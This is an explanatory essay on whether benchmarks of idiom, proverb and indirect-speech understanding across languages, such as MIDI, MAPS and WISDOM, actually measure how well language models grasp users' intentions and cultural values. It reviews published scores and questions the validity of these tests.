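# Figurative and Indirect Speech Across Languages as a Test of Whether AI Models Understand Users' Values and Intentions

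## What the test assumes

Figurative speech uses words to mean something other than their literal sense. Every language has it, and much of it is specific to a community, so a foreigner who knows every word of a phrase may still not understand it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now answer users in dozens of languages, and researchers have tested them on many such phrases. Some of these researchers take the results as a sign of how well a model understands the community that uses the phrases, including what its members value.

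Attia, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Understanding*, explicitly treat figurative language in Arabic and English as "a proxy for cultural competence". Chafik, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *WISDOM*, a collection of nearly 40,000 proverbs, write that proverbs "often express values indirectly". *Same Lesson, Different Story* (2026), a study in which models wrote stories from proverbs, describes folk proverbs as embodying social values and cultural norms, though it does not treat the stories as representing a whole culture. These views are plausible, but they take for granted several steps between knowing a phrase and understanding a person.

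### The terms

An idiom is a fixed phrase whose meaning a listener cannot work out from its words alone. For example, "kick the bucket" means to die. A proverb is a fixed saying that gives a general lesson, usually through a concrete image. Outsiders are more likely to understand a proverb than an idiom, because its image often suggests the lesson, though it can also suggest the wrong one.

Indirect speech is a request, refusal, offer or criticism that someone makes by saying something else. The words may keep their ordinary meaning. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, a passenger in a crowded subway tells another, "You're standing on my foot." The passenger literally states only a fact, but is also asking the other to move. "Can you reach the salt?" works in a similar way. According to a bibliography entry from the publisher John Benjamins, this question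 makes a good request, when other questions about salt would not, because it makes no sense to ask someone for salt they cannot reach. Asking whether they can reach it therefore brings the request to mind.

Pragmatics is the study of how listeners get from a speaker's words to the speaker's meaning in context. Much of it concerns implicature, what a speaker conveys without stating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatics* (2006) gives the example of someone who answers an invitation to lunch with "I have a one o'clock class I'm not prepared for." On the philosopher Paul Grice's account, roughly, the listener assumes that the speaker is cooperating, so the answer must bear on the invitation. Being unprepared for class is a reason to skip lunch, and the speaker can tell that the listener will notice this and does nothing to prevent it. The listener therefore concludes that the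 speaker is declining.

That reasoning can easily fail. The speaker can cancel the refusal by adding "but I'll come anyway", so the same words do not always imply one. The reasoning also depends on background knowledge, in this case about when people eat. A listener from a town where lunch starts at three might not hear a refusal.

Cultural value competence is the ability to infer what a user from a given community is likely to care about, and to respond accordingly, without assuming that every member agrees. What a user cares about here means their values, which *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) defines as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". Suppose a woman takes the bus because it is cheap, and wants to save money to support her parents. Cheapness is a criterion in her choice, but only as a means, and the value behind it is her care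 for her parents. Someone who knew only that she takes the bus would probably guess that value wrong.

### Four inferences

To get from a phrase to cultural value competence, a test has to join four inferences:

1. Meaning: what does the expression mean in this community?
2. Intention: what is the speaker doing by using it here?
3. Value: what does the speaker care about, such that they would do that?
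4. Reply: what answer suits this person in this situation?

A listener can understand every word of a sentence and still not know what the speaker intends by it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "You'll be more punctual in the future" may be a prediction, a command or a threat. Philosophers call this aspect of an utterance its force.

A model that identifies what a user intends may still not know what the user values. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes a machine that does what its user instructs from one that does what its user intends, and treats preferences and values as separate from both. People can intend things that are bad for them, even when they express the intention clearly. Some instructions, such as "do what is best for everyone", make no sense to a machine that has no grasp of values.

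Researchers often group these skills together. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), a classification of model skills, lists figurative language, indirect speech acts, politeness and sociocultural meaning under the single heading of pragmatic competence. In *Pragmatics in the Era of Large Language Models*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) sort the existing test sets more finely. They separate implicature, speech acts and social pragmatics (the influence of culture, power and relationships on language), though they acknowledge that the categories overlap. Neither scheme is evidence about whether models that are better at one of these skills are also better at the others, though a common heading makes that tempting to assume.

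### The water-sellers' village

Egyptians have a proverb, "Don't sell water in the village of water-sellers." Attia and colleagues give its meaning as "Don't try to outsmart the experts" and trace it to a time when water-sellers lived together, carried water up from the Nile and sold it around the city's neighbourhoods. Newcomers would try to sell in the water-sellers' own village, where everyone had plenty. The saying is still common, partly because of a popular song.

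Suppose a young man in Cairo writes to a chatbot. At his uncle's tailoring shop, he told his uncle in front of a customer that he was cutting a jacket wrong. His uncle was cutting it correctly. That evening, his aunt told the young man not to sell water in the water-sellers' village. He asks the chatbot what he should say to her.

A model that reads the proverb literally, or nearly so, will take it as advice to open a shop elsewhere because the market is full. It might then tell the young man that his aunt does not want him to become a tailor. A subtler mistake is to translate the proverb by its image. The English saying "carrying coals to Newcastle" has almost the same image but means a pointless effort. "Teaching your grandmother to suck eggs" is closer in meaning, though its image is different.

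A model that gets the proverb's meaning right may still misread the aunt. The dictionary presents the proverb as advice, which concerns the future, but the scene in the shop is over. In the Arabic Language Blog's *The story behind this Egyptian Proverb* (2020), the linguist Hanan Ben Nafa gives a slightly different meaning (don't get into an argument with people who know more than you do) and explains that people say it when someone has tried to be clever and failed, to make fun of that person's lack of common sense. So the aunt is probably teasing her nephew or scolding him, and perhaps hinting that he owes his uncle an apology. A model that knows only the dictionary meaning could suggest a stiff reply to her joke, in which he thanks her for the advice and promises to remember it.

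It is hard to be sure of her intention, though, especially without her tone, which the young man's message does not include. Philosophers disagree even about simpler cases, such as whether a friend who asks if you intend to quit smoking is suggesting that you quit or only revealing that she hopes you will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leans towards the second reading and reports a dispute that has run for decades. If a multiple-choice question allows only one correct intention, a defensible reading can therefore be scored as wrong.

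A model that recognises the scolding must still identify the value behind it. The aunt may care about respect for age, respect for skill, her husband's standing with his customers, peace in the family, or keeping her nephew from making a fool of himself. The proverb is compatible with all of these. A model that concludes from it that "Egyptians value deference to their elders" has relied on the uncle's age, which is part of this story but not of the proverb. The uncle happens to be both old and expert, but if he lectured a young programmer about code, someone could use the same proverb against him.

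It also matters whose values count, because the user is the nephew, and he may find his aunt old-fashioned. Attia and colleagues, discussing how hard it is to label the connotations of sayings, warn that "values are not universally shared". That warning applies within a family as well as between countries.

A model can get all of this right and still reply badly. It could answer with a long history of the Nile water trade, or draft a graceful apology in Standard Arabic, which is too formal for talking to an aunt. Knowing what an idiom means is different enough from knowing where it belongs that Attia and colleagues test the two separately. For the second, they ask models to pick the idiom that suits a given sentence, which is still a narrower task than composing a reply.

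A model can also give a fitting reply without understanding what the proverb's water-sellers have to do with the situation. Even if it has never seen the proverb, it can gather from the rest of the message that the young man corrected his uncle in public, that he was wrong, and that his aunt commented on it. It could then reasonably suggest that he make a self-deprecating joke to his aunt and apologize quietly to his uncle.

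The four inferences, about meaning, intention, value and reply, need not form a ladder in which each step depends on the ones below it. The psychologist Herbert Clark described conversation as joint action on several levels: the listener attends to the speaker, identifies the words, recognises the meaning and considers what the speaker proposes. As Abbaschian (2026) summarises it in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, nobody completes a level without completing every level beneath it, so success at a higher level is evidence of success at the lower ones. If the four inferences worked this way, a model that failed on meaning would fail on the other three, and an idiom test would be very efficient. But the message from Cairo contains several clues besides the proverb, and a model can use them to get the later inferences right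 even if it misreads the proverb. Abbaschian departs from a strict hierarchy for a different reason: a later stage can go wrong even when every earlier one went right. Both can happen in the nephew's case.

### Thomas's two kinds of failure

In 1983 the linguist Jenny Thomas distinguished two ways that people from different speech communities misunderstand each other. In pragmalinguistic failure, they differ over how people conventionally express a speech act, so the listener misjudges the force of the utterance. In sociopragmatic failure, they differ over what is socially appropriate. Abbaschian notes that neither kind requires anyone to be bad at the language.

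"Have you eaten?" is a routine greeting in Chinese, but English speakers may find it intrusive. A visitor who answers by describing her lunch, or who waits for an invitation, has misunderstood what the speaker meant. Another visitor may know that it is a greeting and still feel that a near-stranger shouldn't ask about her meals. A phrasebook would help only the first visitor, because the second already knows what the phrase means but has a different sense of what strangers may ask each other.

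What goes into a judgement of that sort? Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, who built the best-known theory of politeness, proposed a rough sum. Some acts, such as criticising a person, threaten that person's "face", meaning roughly their self-esteem. The weight of the threat is

W = D + P + R

where D is the social distance between speaker and listener, P is the listener's power over the speaker, and R is how serious an imposition the culture considers the act to be. Brown and Levinson offered it as an approximation. The heavier the act, the more a speaker has reason to soften it or to avoid it.

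The sum shows how a model could have one of the two abilities without the other. A model might have learned every phrase that Egyptians use to soften a criticism, and how much each one softens it, but still set P too low for a nephew and his uncle. It would then write a correction that is fine between friends but too blunt for the tailoring shop. A model could also judge the relationship correctly but not know the local phrase that suits it. It has to judge the relationship even when nobody uses an idiom or a proverb, which is most of the time.

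On the other hand, a model trained on a great deal of Egyptian conversation has seen sayings together with the occasions on which people used them, and it would be odd if it had learned only the sayings. A model that learned the same sayings from a dictionary would have seen definitions but few examples of use. So knowledge of phrases and knowledge of norms may go together in some models and not in others. Thomas's distinction concerns people, and it establishes only that a person can have one without the other. Researchers have to measure how often this happens in language models.

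### The question

The test assumes that a model's failures to interpret figurative expressions help predict whether it will misread intentions, misjudge values and reply badly, even after accounting for its general ability.

The test has to account for general ability, meaning how well a model does on tasks that have nothing to do with figurative speech. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes model size as an important predictor of pragmatic competence, and larger models tend to do better at most other things as well. A ranking of models by their knowledge of proverbs would therefore probably resemble a ranking by their grasp of values, even if knowing proverbs contributed nothing to that grasp. Similarly, shoe size predicts reading skill among schoolchildren because older children have bigger feet and read better.

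A simple equation makes the comparison explicit. Let V be a model's score at inferring values, F its score on figurative speech and G its general ability:

V = a + bG + cF + error

If c is close to zero, the figurative score adds nothing to G, and the proverb test is a roundabout measure of a model's capability. If c is clearly positive, the test measures something beyond capability. Researchers can run the same check on intentions or replies by replacing V with those scores.

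"Predict" also has a narrow sense and a broad one. In the narrow sense, a model that does not know the water-sellers proverb will sometimes misread a person who uses it. This is almost certainly true, and a developer can fix it by teaching the model the proverb. In the broad sense, a model that does badly on Egyptian sayings in general will also misjudge Egyptian users who write plainly. Anyone who calls figurative speech a proxy for cultural competence needs the broad sense, which raises questions of construct validity (whether a test measures the quality it is said to measure) and predictive validity (whether its scores forecast behaviour outside the test).

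One way to control for general ability is to test a single model on sayings and value questions from both Egypt and Britain, each in the local language. If the model does worse on both the Egyptian sayings and the Egyptian value questions, a difference in general ability cannot explain the gap, but the amount of Egyptian Arabic in its training text still could.

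## Idioms: remembering a meaning and reading it in context

A model can interpret an idiom correctly in two ways. It may have learned the meaning in training, so that it associates "kick the bucket" with "die" much as it associates "the capital of France" with "Paris". Or it may infer the meaning from the surrounding text, just as someone who has never heard the phrase can still infer from "he kicked the bucket in March and left his sister the house" that the man died.

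Remembering an idiom's meaning and working it out from context give the same answer on an ordinary test question, so researchers change the question. Without the surrounding text, a model has to rely on memory or guess from the phrase's image. If researchers instead put the phrase in a sentence where it has its ordinary meaning, such as "he kicked the bucket and spilled the paint", the remembered meaning is wrong, and the model has to use the rest of the sentence to find the right one.

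*Rolling the DICE on Idiomaticity* (Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi, 2024) paired English sentences in this way. GPT-4o classified about 87% of each kind correctly, but got every sentence right for only 49% of the idioms. Older tests that only offered two possible meanings were already becoming too easy. *Comparative Study of Multilingual Idioms and Similes in Large Language Models* (Khoshtab, Namazifard and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, among others, and described these older tests as "nearing saturation" in many languages, because the idioms and their meanings are in the training data.

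### What models remember

For *Memorization or Reasoning?*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025) collected 64,660 idioms, proverbs and slang phrases in English, German, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Turkish. They tested whether a model had memorised each phrase by asking it to supply the missing last word. A model that completes "every cloud has a silver" with "lining" has presumably seen the saying before. They then asked the model to choose the phrase's meaning from five options, without context, and counted the answer as right only if the model chose correctly three times, with the options in a different order each time.

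GPT-4o identified the meaning of 96% of the English idioms it could complete and 90% of those it could not. In Turkish, the figures were 86% and 72%. In all six languages, all four models did better on the idioms they could complete, but the gap was never more than 16 percentage points.

Kim and colleagues conclude that models combine memory with reasoning. That may well be true, but completing an idiom only shows memory for its wording. People often know what a saying means but get its ending wrong. In Korean, DeepSeek-V3 completed 31% of the idioms and identified the meanings of 56%, while GPT-4o completed 26% and identified the meanings of 73%. So models had probably learned the meanings of some idioms that count as "unmemorised".

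The researchers also had each model rate, from 1 to 5, how closely an idiom's meaning follows from its words. GPT-4o's ratings averaged 2.7 for the English idioms it got right and 2.1 for those it got wrong. This suggests that it can guess some meanings from the words, though a meaning also seems easier to guess once you know it.

Adding an example sentence helped every model, most of all in Korean and Turkish. Instructions to think step by step raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy in Korean and Turkish but lowered it in the other four languages. QwQ-32B, a related model trained to reason before it answers, did best in all six. But the example sentences illustrated each idiom's figurative meaning, so these questions don't show what a model does when the context conflicts with the memorized meaning.

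### How native speakers built MIDI

Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages*, set up that conflict on a large scale. Their dataset MIDI, whose first version dates from November 2025, has 2,278 idioms in 18 languages and dialects, not including English. They group the languages into three tiers by digital presence and institutional support. The high-resource tier is Chinese, Japanese and Russian, and the medium tier is Indonesian, Vietnamese and Emirati Arabic. The other twelve are low-resource languages, with little digital text for models to learn from, and include Yoruba, Tamil, Kazakh, and Egyptian, Moroccan and Syrian Arabic.

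Native speakers chose idioms that are common in their own language, and at least two of them checked each one. They wrote a sentence that uses each idiom figuratively and, where the phrase can also be taken literally, another that uses it that way. In Yoruba, for example, "Is it fish or crab?" means "Is it positive or negative?" In the literal sentence, someone asks what a person wants with their food.

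Each use also has a short dialogue. GPT-5 drafted the dialogues and the answer options, and the native speakers revised them. In Yoruba, Minangkabau (a language of Sumatra) and Emirati Arabic, the drafts were so poor that the speakers rewrote almost everything. Since 1,911 of the idioms have a literal use, the dataset contains 8,378 sentences and dialogues.

The model reads the sentence or dialogue and then a question, "What does the phrase … mean?" It chooses from four options: the phrase's figurative meaning, its literal meaning, a wrong figurative meaning, and a wrong literal meaning. Random guessing would get 25% right.

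One of the Vietnamese items concerns *bắt cá hai tay*, roughly "catching fish with both hands". In the dialogue, a friend has heard that Minh is flirting with two classmates at the same time. Another friend confirms it and adds that Minh can't decide between them. The first replies that this is clearly *bắt cá hai tay*. In English, the options are:

- A. A talent for catching fish with both hands
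- B. A hard-working person who does many things at once
- C. Catching two fish at the same time
- D. Cunning behaviour by someone who wants to have many things

D is correct. A model that chooses A has taken the phrase literally, though the conversation isn't about fishing. C is also literal, but a model that chooses it may at least have detected that Minh is pursuing two things at once.

A model that chooses B has recognised that the phrase is figurative, and even that it involves doing several things at once, but has mistaken a criticism for a compliment. It might then congratulate Minh on his energy. All three wrong answers lose the model one point each, but B is the worst of them for anyone who hopes to learn about a community's values from its idioms.

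The right answer is less informative, because a model could choose D either from remembering the idiom or because nobody would call Minh hard-working for flirting with two classmates. Researchers can find out which by removing the dialogue. B then becomes plausible, since a person using both hands sounds busy, and a model that switches from D to B was relying on the conversation. Researchers could also put the phrase in a scene at a fishpond, where it would be literal and D would be wrong. MIDI has no literal uses of any of its 100 Vietnamese idioms, including this one.

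### Knowing the idiom and misreading the sentence

Almheiri and colleagues tested nine models. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall, answering 75.5% of questions correctly, followed by GPT-5.2 with 74.4%. The best open model, Gemma-3 27B, reached 71%. The makers of Gemini and GPT have since released newer models. Scores differed greatly between figurative and literal uses, as the table shows in per cent for four of the models and for the average of all nine.

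| Model | High tier, figurative | High tier, literal | Medium tier, figurative | Medium tier, literal | Low tier, figurative | Low tier, literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97.0 | 35.2 | 97.2 | 76.8 | 86.7 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6 | 40.2 | 99.2 | 72.1 | 94.8 | 52.9 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 96.9 | 43.8 | 96.2 | 71.7 | 76.4 | 53.3 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 79.4 | 67.0 | 57.9 | 80.7 | 35.7 | 60.1 |
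| Average of nine | 76.0 | 42.8 | 64.0 | 55.2 | 55.7 | 44.5 |

On Chinese, Japanese and Russian idioms, GPT-5.2 was right on 97.0% of figurative uses and 35.2% of literal ones. When the researchers removed the surrounding sentences and dialogues and asked for the figurative meaning, it scored 97.8%, so the context had not improved its accuracy on figurative uses.

Compare it with an imaginary program that ignores the context and always recites the meaning it has memorised. Let *p* be the share of questions in which the idiom is figurative, F the accuracy on those questions, and L the accuracy on literal ones:

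score = pF + (1 − p)L

The reciting program might have an F of 98% and would have an L of zero. On a test with only figurative uses (p = 1), the program would score 98%, slightly higher than GPT-5.2. If half the uses were literal, the program would score 49% and GPT-5.2 about 66%. So GPT-5.2 reads the context to some extent, but a test without literal uses couldn't distinguish it from a program that ignores the context.

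This is a serious problem for using idioms to test cultural understanding. A high score on figurative uses alone may measure little more than vocabulary. To infer what a person intends, a model has to notice the details of the particular situation, including any that count against a phrase's usual meaning, and a model that remembers idioms well may not do that.

The questions about literal uses may be unfair, because "What does the phrase mean?" sounds like a request for the dictionary meaning. A model might give that meaning even if it had understood the sentence, although the instructions tell it to choose according to the context. Almheiri and colleagues therefore had native speakers of nine of the languages answer the same questions for a tenth of the idioms. The speakers got 97% of figurative uses and 89% of literal ones right, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got 95% and 59% on the same sample.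 In Russian, people got 98% of the literal uses right and Gemini got 30%. The samples are small (about twenty idioms in Russian and ten in most of the other languages), but the wording is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

The Japanese results are less clear, because people got only 80% of the literal uses right. The researchers acknowledge that this is probably because they wrote the answer options to fit the dialogues. Some Japanese phrases have several literal readings, so the option counted as correct doesn't always match the sentence.

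The same flaw complicates the comparison between sentences and dialogues. On average, the nine models got 54% right with sentences and 59% with dialogues. In low-resource languages, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 68.5% with sentences to 77.1% with dialogues, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 69.5% to 78.2%. The dialogues are more than twice as long, so they probably contain more clues, particularly for a model that doesn't know the idiom. But part of the improvement may come from options that fit the dialogues better than the sentences.

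Models recall idioms' meanings less well in low-resource languages. Without context, GPT-5.2 identified 84% of the figurative meanings and Gemma-3 identified 67%. When the prompt included both the context and the idiom's meaning in English, GPT-5.2 reached 96% and Gemma-3 reached 91%. This second condition, which Almheiri and colleagues treat as a test of reasoning, is an easy one, because a model given the English meaning only needs to find the option in Tamil or Yoruba that matches it.

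### Why the medium tier came out best

On figurative uses, the nine-model average is highest in the languages with the most text, falling from 76% in the high tier to 64% in the medium tier and 56% in the low tier. When all uses are counted, the medium tier has the highest average, at 61% against 59% for the high tier. The gap is much larger for GPT-5.2, which scores about 91% in the medium tier and 66% in the high tier.

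The mix of questions partly explains the medium tier's lead in the nine-model average. None of the Vietnamese idioms and only 57 of the 108 Indonesian ones have a literal use, whereas nearly all of the Chinese, Japanese and Russian ones do. The medium tier therefore has fewer questions about literal uses, which models find harder. If figurative and literal uses counted equally in both tiers, the lead would almost disappear (59.6% against 59.4%).

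For GPT-5.2, equal weights would lower the medium tier's score only to 87%. Most of that tier's lead comes from literal uses in Indonesian and Emirati Arabic, where the model got 77% right, more than twice its rate in the high tier. Almheiri and colleagues suggest that the training text in medium-resource languages may be cleaner. Or the literal sentences in those two languages may happen to contain more obvious clues. The dataset can't show which explanation is right, because the idioms differ from language to language.

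### Over-reading

To see which reading models favour, the researchers gave them each phrase without context and asked them to choose between its figurative and literal meanings. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the figurative meaning 90% of the time and GPT-5.2 77%. This is a reasonable default, since most people who ask what "kick the bucket" means want to know the figurative meaning. It is a mistake when the model sticks to that meaning in a sentence about someone knocking over a bucket of paint. With indirect speech, models tend to make the opposite mistake and read too literally.

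Almheiri and colleagues argue that a strong figurative default makes a model worse at literal uses. Their best example is Mixtral, which had practically no default and the highest accuracy on literal uses, 64%. But a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had no figurative default either and got only 39% right. Across the nine models, the strength of the default is barely related to accuracy on literal uses. The gap within a single model, such as GPT-5.2's 97% and 35%, is much better evidence that remembered meanings override context.

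Almheiri and colleagues also tried to steer two small models, Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-3 4B, towards memory or reasoning by adding a vector to their internal activations. Steering in either direction raised accuracy by less than one point on average. They take this as a sign that the two abilities are hard to separate, and that a remembered meaning gives the model something to reason with. The idea is plausible, but the effects are too small to support it strongly.

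Weaker models still make the older mistake of reading idioms literally. In *When Meaning Isn't Literal*, Das, Guha and colleagues (2026) trained a system on Hindi, Bengali and Thai idioms, using the small models Gemma2-9B and PaliGemma2-10B. One Bengali idiom, literally "hitting with a shoe while smiling sweetly", means hurting someone while pretending affection. The system explained it as a remark about mixed emotions or odd behaviour with footwear. It made similar errors on 360 of 600 idioms. A developer who saw only those errors might train a model to prefer figurative readings, which would not help a model like GPT-5.2.

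### Choosing an expression for a conversation

Understanding an idiom in someone else's sentence is probably easier than knowing when to use it. In 2025, researchers in South Korea had models fill a gap in short English, Chinese and Korean dialogues by choosing from four expressions. They also had the models label single sentences as figurative or literal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.84 on the English sentences and 0.72 on the English dialogues, where 1 is a perfect score.

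The researchers see a general gap between recognising figurative speech and using it. Some of that gap comes from the format, because a random guess is right half the time on the sentences but only a quarter of the time on the dialogues. In Chinese, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored higher on the dialogues (0.79) than on the sentences (0.73). The gap was much wider for most of the smaller models.

The differences between kinds of figurative speech are more revealing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.90 in all three languages when the missing expression was an idiom, but between 0.39 and 0.50 when it was sarcastic. Having memorised an idiom gives a model a good start, but sarcasm has no fixed wording to memorise. "What a great colleague" may be sincere or bitter, and only the situation shows which. MIDI's literal uses expose the same weakness in reading context, even though they are not figurative.

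### Idioms in pictures

In some kinds of test, models do not over-read idioms. *MWE-2026 Shared Task* (Arslan, Wilkens and colleagues, 2026) describes AdMIRe 2, a competition in 15 languages. Each item has five pictures and a sentence that uses a phrase either figuratively or literally. One picture shows the figurative meaning, one shows the literal meaning, two are loosely related to one or the other, and one is unrelated. A system has to rank the best picture first, and random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

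The winning system used GPT-5.1 to analyse the sentence and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge the pictures. It ranked the right picture first in 60% of items (67% for literal uses and 55% for figurative ones). Six of the eight systems in the final ranking did better on literal uses, the reverse of the pattern in MIDI, even though Gemini 2.5 Pro appears in both.

The likely reason is that literal meanings are easier to draw. *A Parallel Cross-Lingual Benchmark for Multimodal Idiomaticity Understanding*, by Torunoğlu-Selamet, Arslan and colleagues, who built the competition's pictures and phrases, suggests a reviewer or a judge as the picture for "armchair critic". A model can interpret the phrase correctly and still fail to match it to a judge, whereas a critic in an armchair is easy to match. Replacing the pictures with captions doesn't remove the difficulty, since the captions describe the same scenes.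 With captions, the winning team's system got 61% on literal uses and 51% on figurative ones.

Models that match words to images may also favour the literal picture before they have any context. Torunoğlu-Selamet and colleagues gave one such model, EVA-CLIP-18B, the phrase without a sentence. In English, it ranked the literal picture first 90% of the time and the figurative one 6%. Ecuadorian Spanish was an exception, with the literal picture first 23% of the time and the figurative one 38%.

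The competition's results are also far below its predecessor's. Pickard, Villavicencio and colleagues (2025) report in *SemEval-2025 Task 1* that the best systems reached human level on a similar task in English and Portuguese. The AdMIRe 2 organisers dropped English from the test and supplied no training examples for most of the new languages.

English also shaped the test because the organisers began with English expressions and had language experts find counterparts in each language. This makes it easy to compare languages, but it favours ideas that many of them share. "Black market" has an idiomatic counterpart in 90% of the languages in the larger dataset, so a model can understand it almost anywhere without knowing much about the people who say it. "Chocolate teapot", for something useless, is harder to translate. Brazilians speak of a basin without a bottom, and the Portuguese of a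 plaster on a wooden leg. An idiom with no English counterpart would not appear on a list made this way, but it could appear in MIDI, where native speakers began with their own languages.

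## Proverbs: finding the lesson, and whether the lesson shows a community's values

A proverb usually gives advice, so it is a more promising guide to what a community values than an idiom such as "chocolate teapot", which describes something.

Anyone who uses proverbs to test whether a model understands a community's values assumes that the score reflects whether the model found the lesson, and that the lesson reflects what the community cares about. Recent models are fairly good at finding lessons, at least in languages with a lot of written text, but the link between those lessons and the community's values is much weaker.

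### Proverbs as a stand-in for shared culture

*Are Multilingual LLMs Culturally-Diverse Reasoners?* (Liu, Koto and colleagues, 2023) proposes proverbs as a proxy for "cultural common ground", the shared knowledge that people in a culture rely on when they reason and talk. Its dataset, MAPS, has 2,313 proverbs and sayings in English, German, Russian, Bengali, Mandarin and Indonesian, each with a short conversation and two possible interpretations.

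In one Mandarin item, A asks B for help with a project. B agrees, but adds that it is better to teach a man to fish than to give him a fish. The model has to decide whether B wants to help with the project or to teach A how to do it, which is a question about B's intention as well as the proverb's meaning. B's "but" provides part of the answer, since it suggests that A won't get quite the help A asked for.

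Liu and colleagues also tested whether models could supply a proverb's last word. Larger models remembered more proverbs, but the models that remembered the most didn't always interpret them best. The 13-billion-parameter version of mT0, a multilingual model, wasn't especially good at completing proverbs in any language, yet it interpreted 83% of the figurative English ones correctly. Models interpreted English proverbs better when they could complete them, but this was not consistently true in Chinese. Liu and colleagues conclude that remembering a proverb doesn't imply reasoning well with it.

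That is probably right, but a test with two options and a helpful conversation is a poor way to measure how much memory matters. Liu and colleagues suggest that models may rely more on context than on memory when they have both. The models are also old, the largest being LLaMA-2 70B. Most of those that had done well did badly when asked what the person did *not* mean, which suggests trouble with the word "not" more than with proverbs.

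In another experiment, they translated the Chinese items into English, corrected the translations by hand and replaced Chinese names with English ones. They then calculated a "culture gap":

culture gap = | A(translated) − max(A(Chinese), A(English)) |

Here A is a model's accuracy. The gap was 5.7 percentage points for mT0 and 19.4 for LLaMA-2 13B. But A(English) is measured on English proverbs, so the questions differ from the Chinese ones. LLaMA-2 was close to guessing in Chinese, so its gap is in effect the difference between its accuracy on translated Chinese proverbs and its accuracy on original English ones. Unfamiliarity with Chinese culture would produce such a gap, but so would harder questions or awkward translations.

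### When a conversation or a story helps

Newer models usually answer this kind of question correctly. *MasalBench* (Kalhor and Bahrak, 2026) has 1,000 questions about Persian proverbs, most of them written with the help of Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each, one person answers another with a proverb, and the model chooses the speaker's purpose from four options. Eight models, including DeepSeek V3.1, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o mini, got between 90% and 94% right. They almost never chose the literal reading. Their wrong answers were usually meanings that fit the dialogue but aren't what the proverb means.

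Kalhor and Bahrak don't report how well the same models do with the proverb deleted. If the models still got 80%, most of the score would measure their ability to follow a conversation.

They do report a harder task, in which the model chooses the English equivalent of a Persian proverb from two options. The wrong one resembles the Persian proverb in wording, tone or imagery. Accuracy fell to between 65% and 79%, and the drop is larger than it looks, because a random guess is now right half the time and not a quarter of the time. A common correction for guessing is

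corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

DeepSeek-R1, the best model at finding equivalents, scores 0.90 on the dialogues but 0.59 on the equivalents. Llama 4 Scout scores 0.87 and 0.29. Both models might have scored higher on the equivalents if the proverbs had come with clues like those in the dialogues. Kalhor and Bahrak also limited answers to five tokens (a few words at most), which may have kept R1 from reasoning before it answered.

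*BRoverbs* (Almeida, Bonás and Santos, 2025) uses stories to test models on Brazilian Portuguese proverbs. GPT-4 wrote three stories for each of 193 proverbs, and the researchers corrected them. The model either picks which of five stories matches a proverb or which of five proverbs matches a story. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, averaged 97%.

The wrong options came at random from other questions, so they are easy to rule out. For example, the correct option for "What comes easy, goes easy" describes a man who wins a fortune gambling and spends it on parties, while the others concern homesickness, a chess tournament, a shoe collection and an aunt's cooking. A model could choose correctly by understanding the words, without knowing anything about Brazil. Some of the proverbs, such as "Don't judge a book by its cover", aren't particularly Brazilian either.

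Almeida and colleagues also rechecked the questions that at least one of four commercial models had missed, and changed about a third of them. This tends to raise scores, because faulty questions that all four models answered "correctly" were not rechecked. The effect is probably small, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet did just as well as GPT-4o, though only GPT-4o was among the four.

Two small Tucano models, with 1.1 and 2.4 billion parameters and trained from scratch on Portuguese, scored about 20%, no better than guessing, while Qwen 2.5 14B reached 93%. A model apparently needs a certain general ability before exposure to the language helps it much, so proverb scores partly measure that ability.

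### Explaining a proverb with no context

In WISDOM, by Chafik and colleagues, a model is given only a proverb and the name of its language or dialect, with no conversation or answer options. It writes one English sentence explaining what the proverb means and how people apply it. In two further tasks, it sorts the proverb into one of 20 themes and names an equivalent proverb in another language. The collection covers 30 languages and dialects, more than half of them regional varieties of Arabic.

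| Model | Explanation, rated by native speakers (0 to 1) | Sorting into themes (F1, 0 to 1) | Exact equivalent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.79 | 0.35 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.64 | 0.32 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.0 |

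Only GPT-5.4 was a large general model. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 are smaller and cheaper than their makers' best models, and the other three models are smaller still. Chafik and colleagues warn that the gap between the commercial and the open models mostly reflects size. The best models available in late 2026 would probably do better on all three tasks.

Gemini's 0.79 is an average quality rating, not the share of proverbs it got right. Native speakers rated each explanation from 1 (unusable) to 5 (flawless), and the researchers rescaled the ratings so that 1 became 0 and 5 became 1. On the original scale, Gemini averaged about 4.1 and Claude Haiku about 3.2. A 3 means the basic meaning is correct but the explanation lacks cultural depth, repeats the proverb or contains filler. So Gemini usually found the lesson, and it lost some marks for style.

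Chafik and colleagues also computed BLEU, which counts the word sequences that an explanation shares with a reference. Gemini scored only slightly higher than Mistral, even though the native speakers mostly found Mistral's explanations close to useless, so the human ratings were worth collecting.

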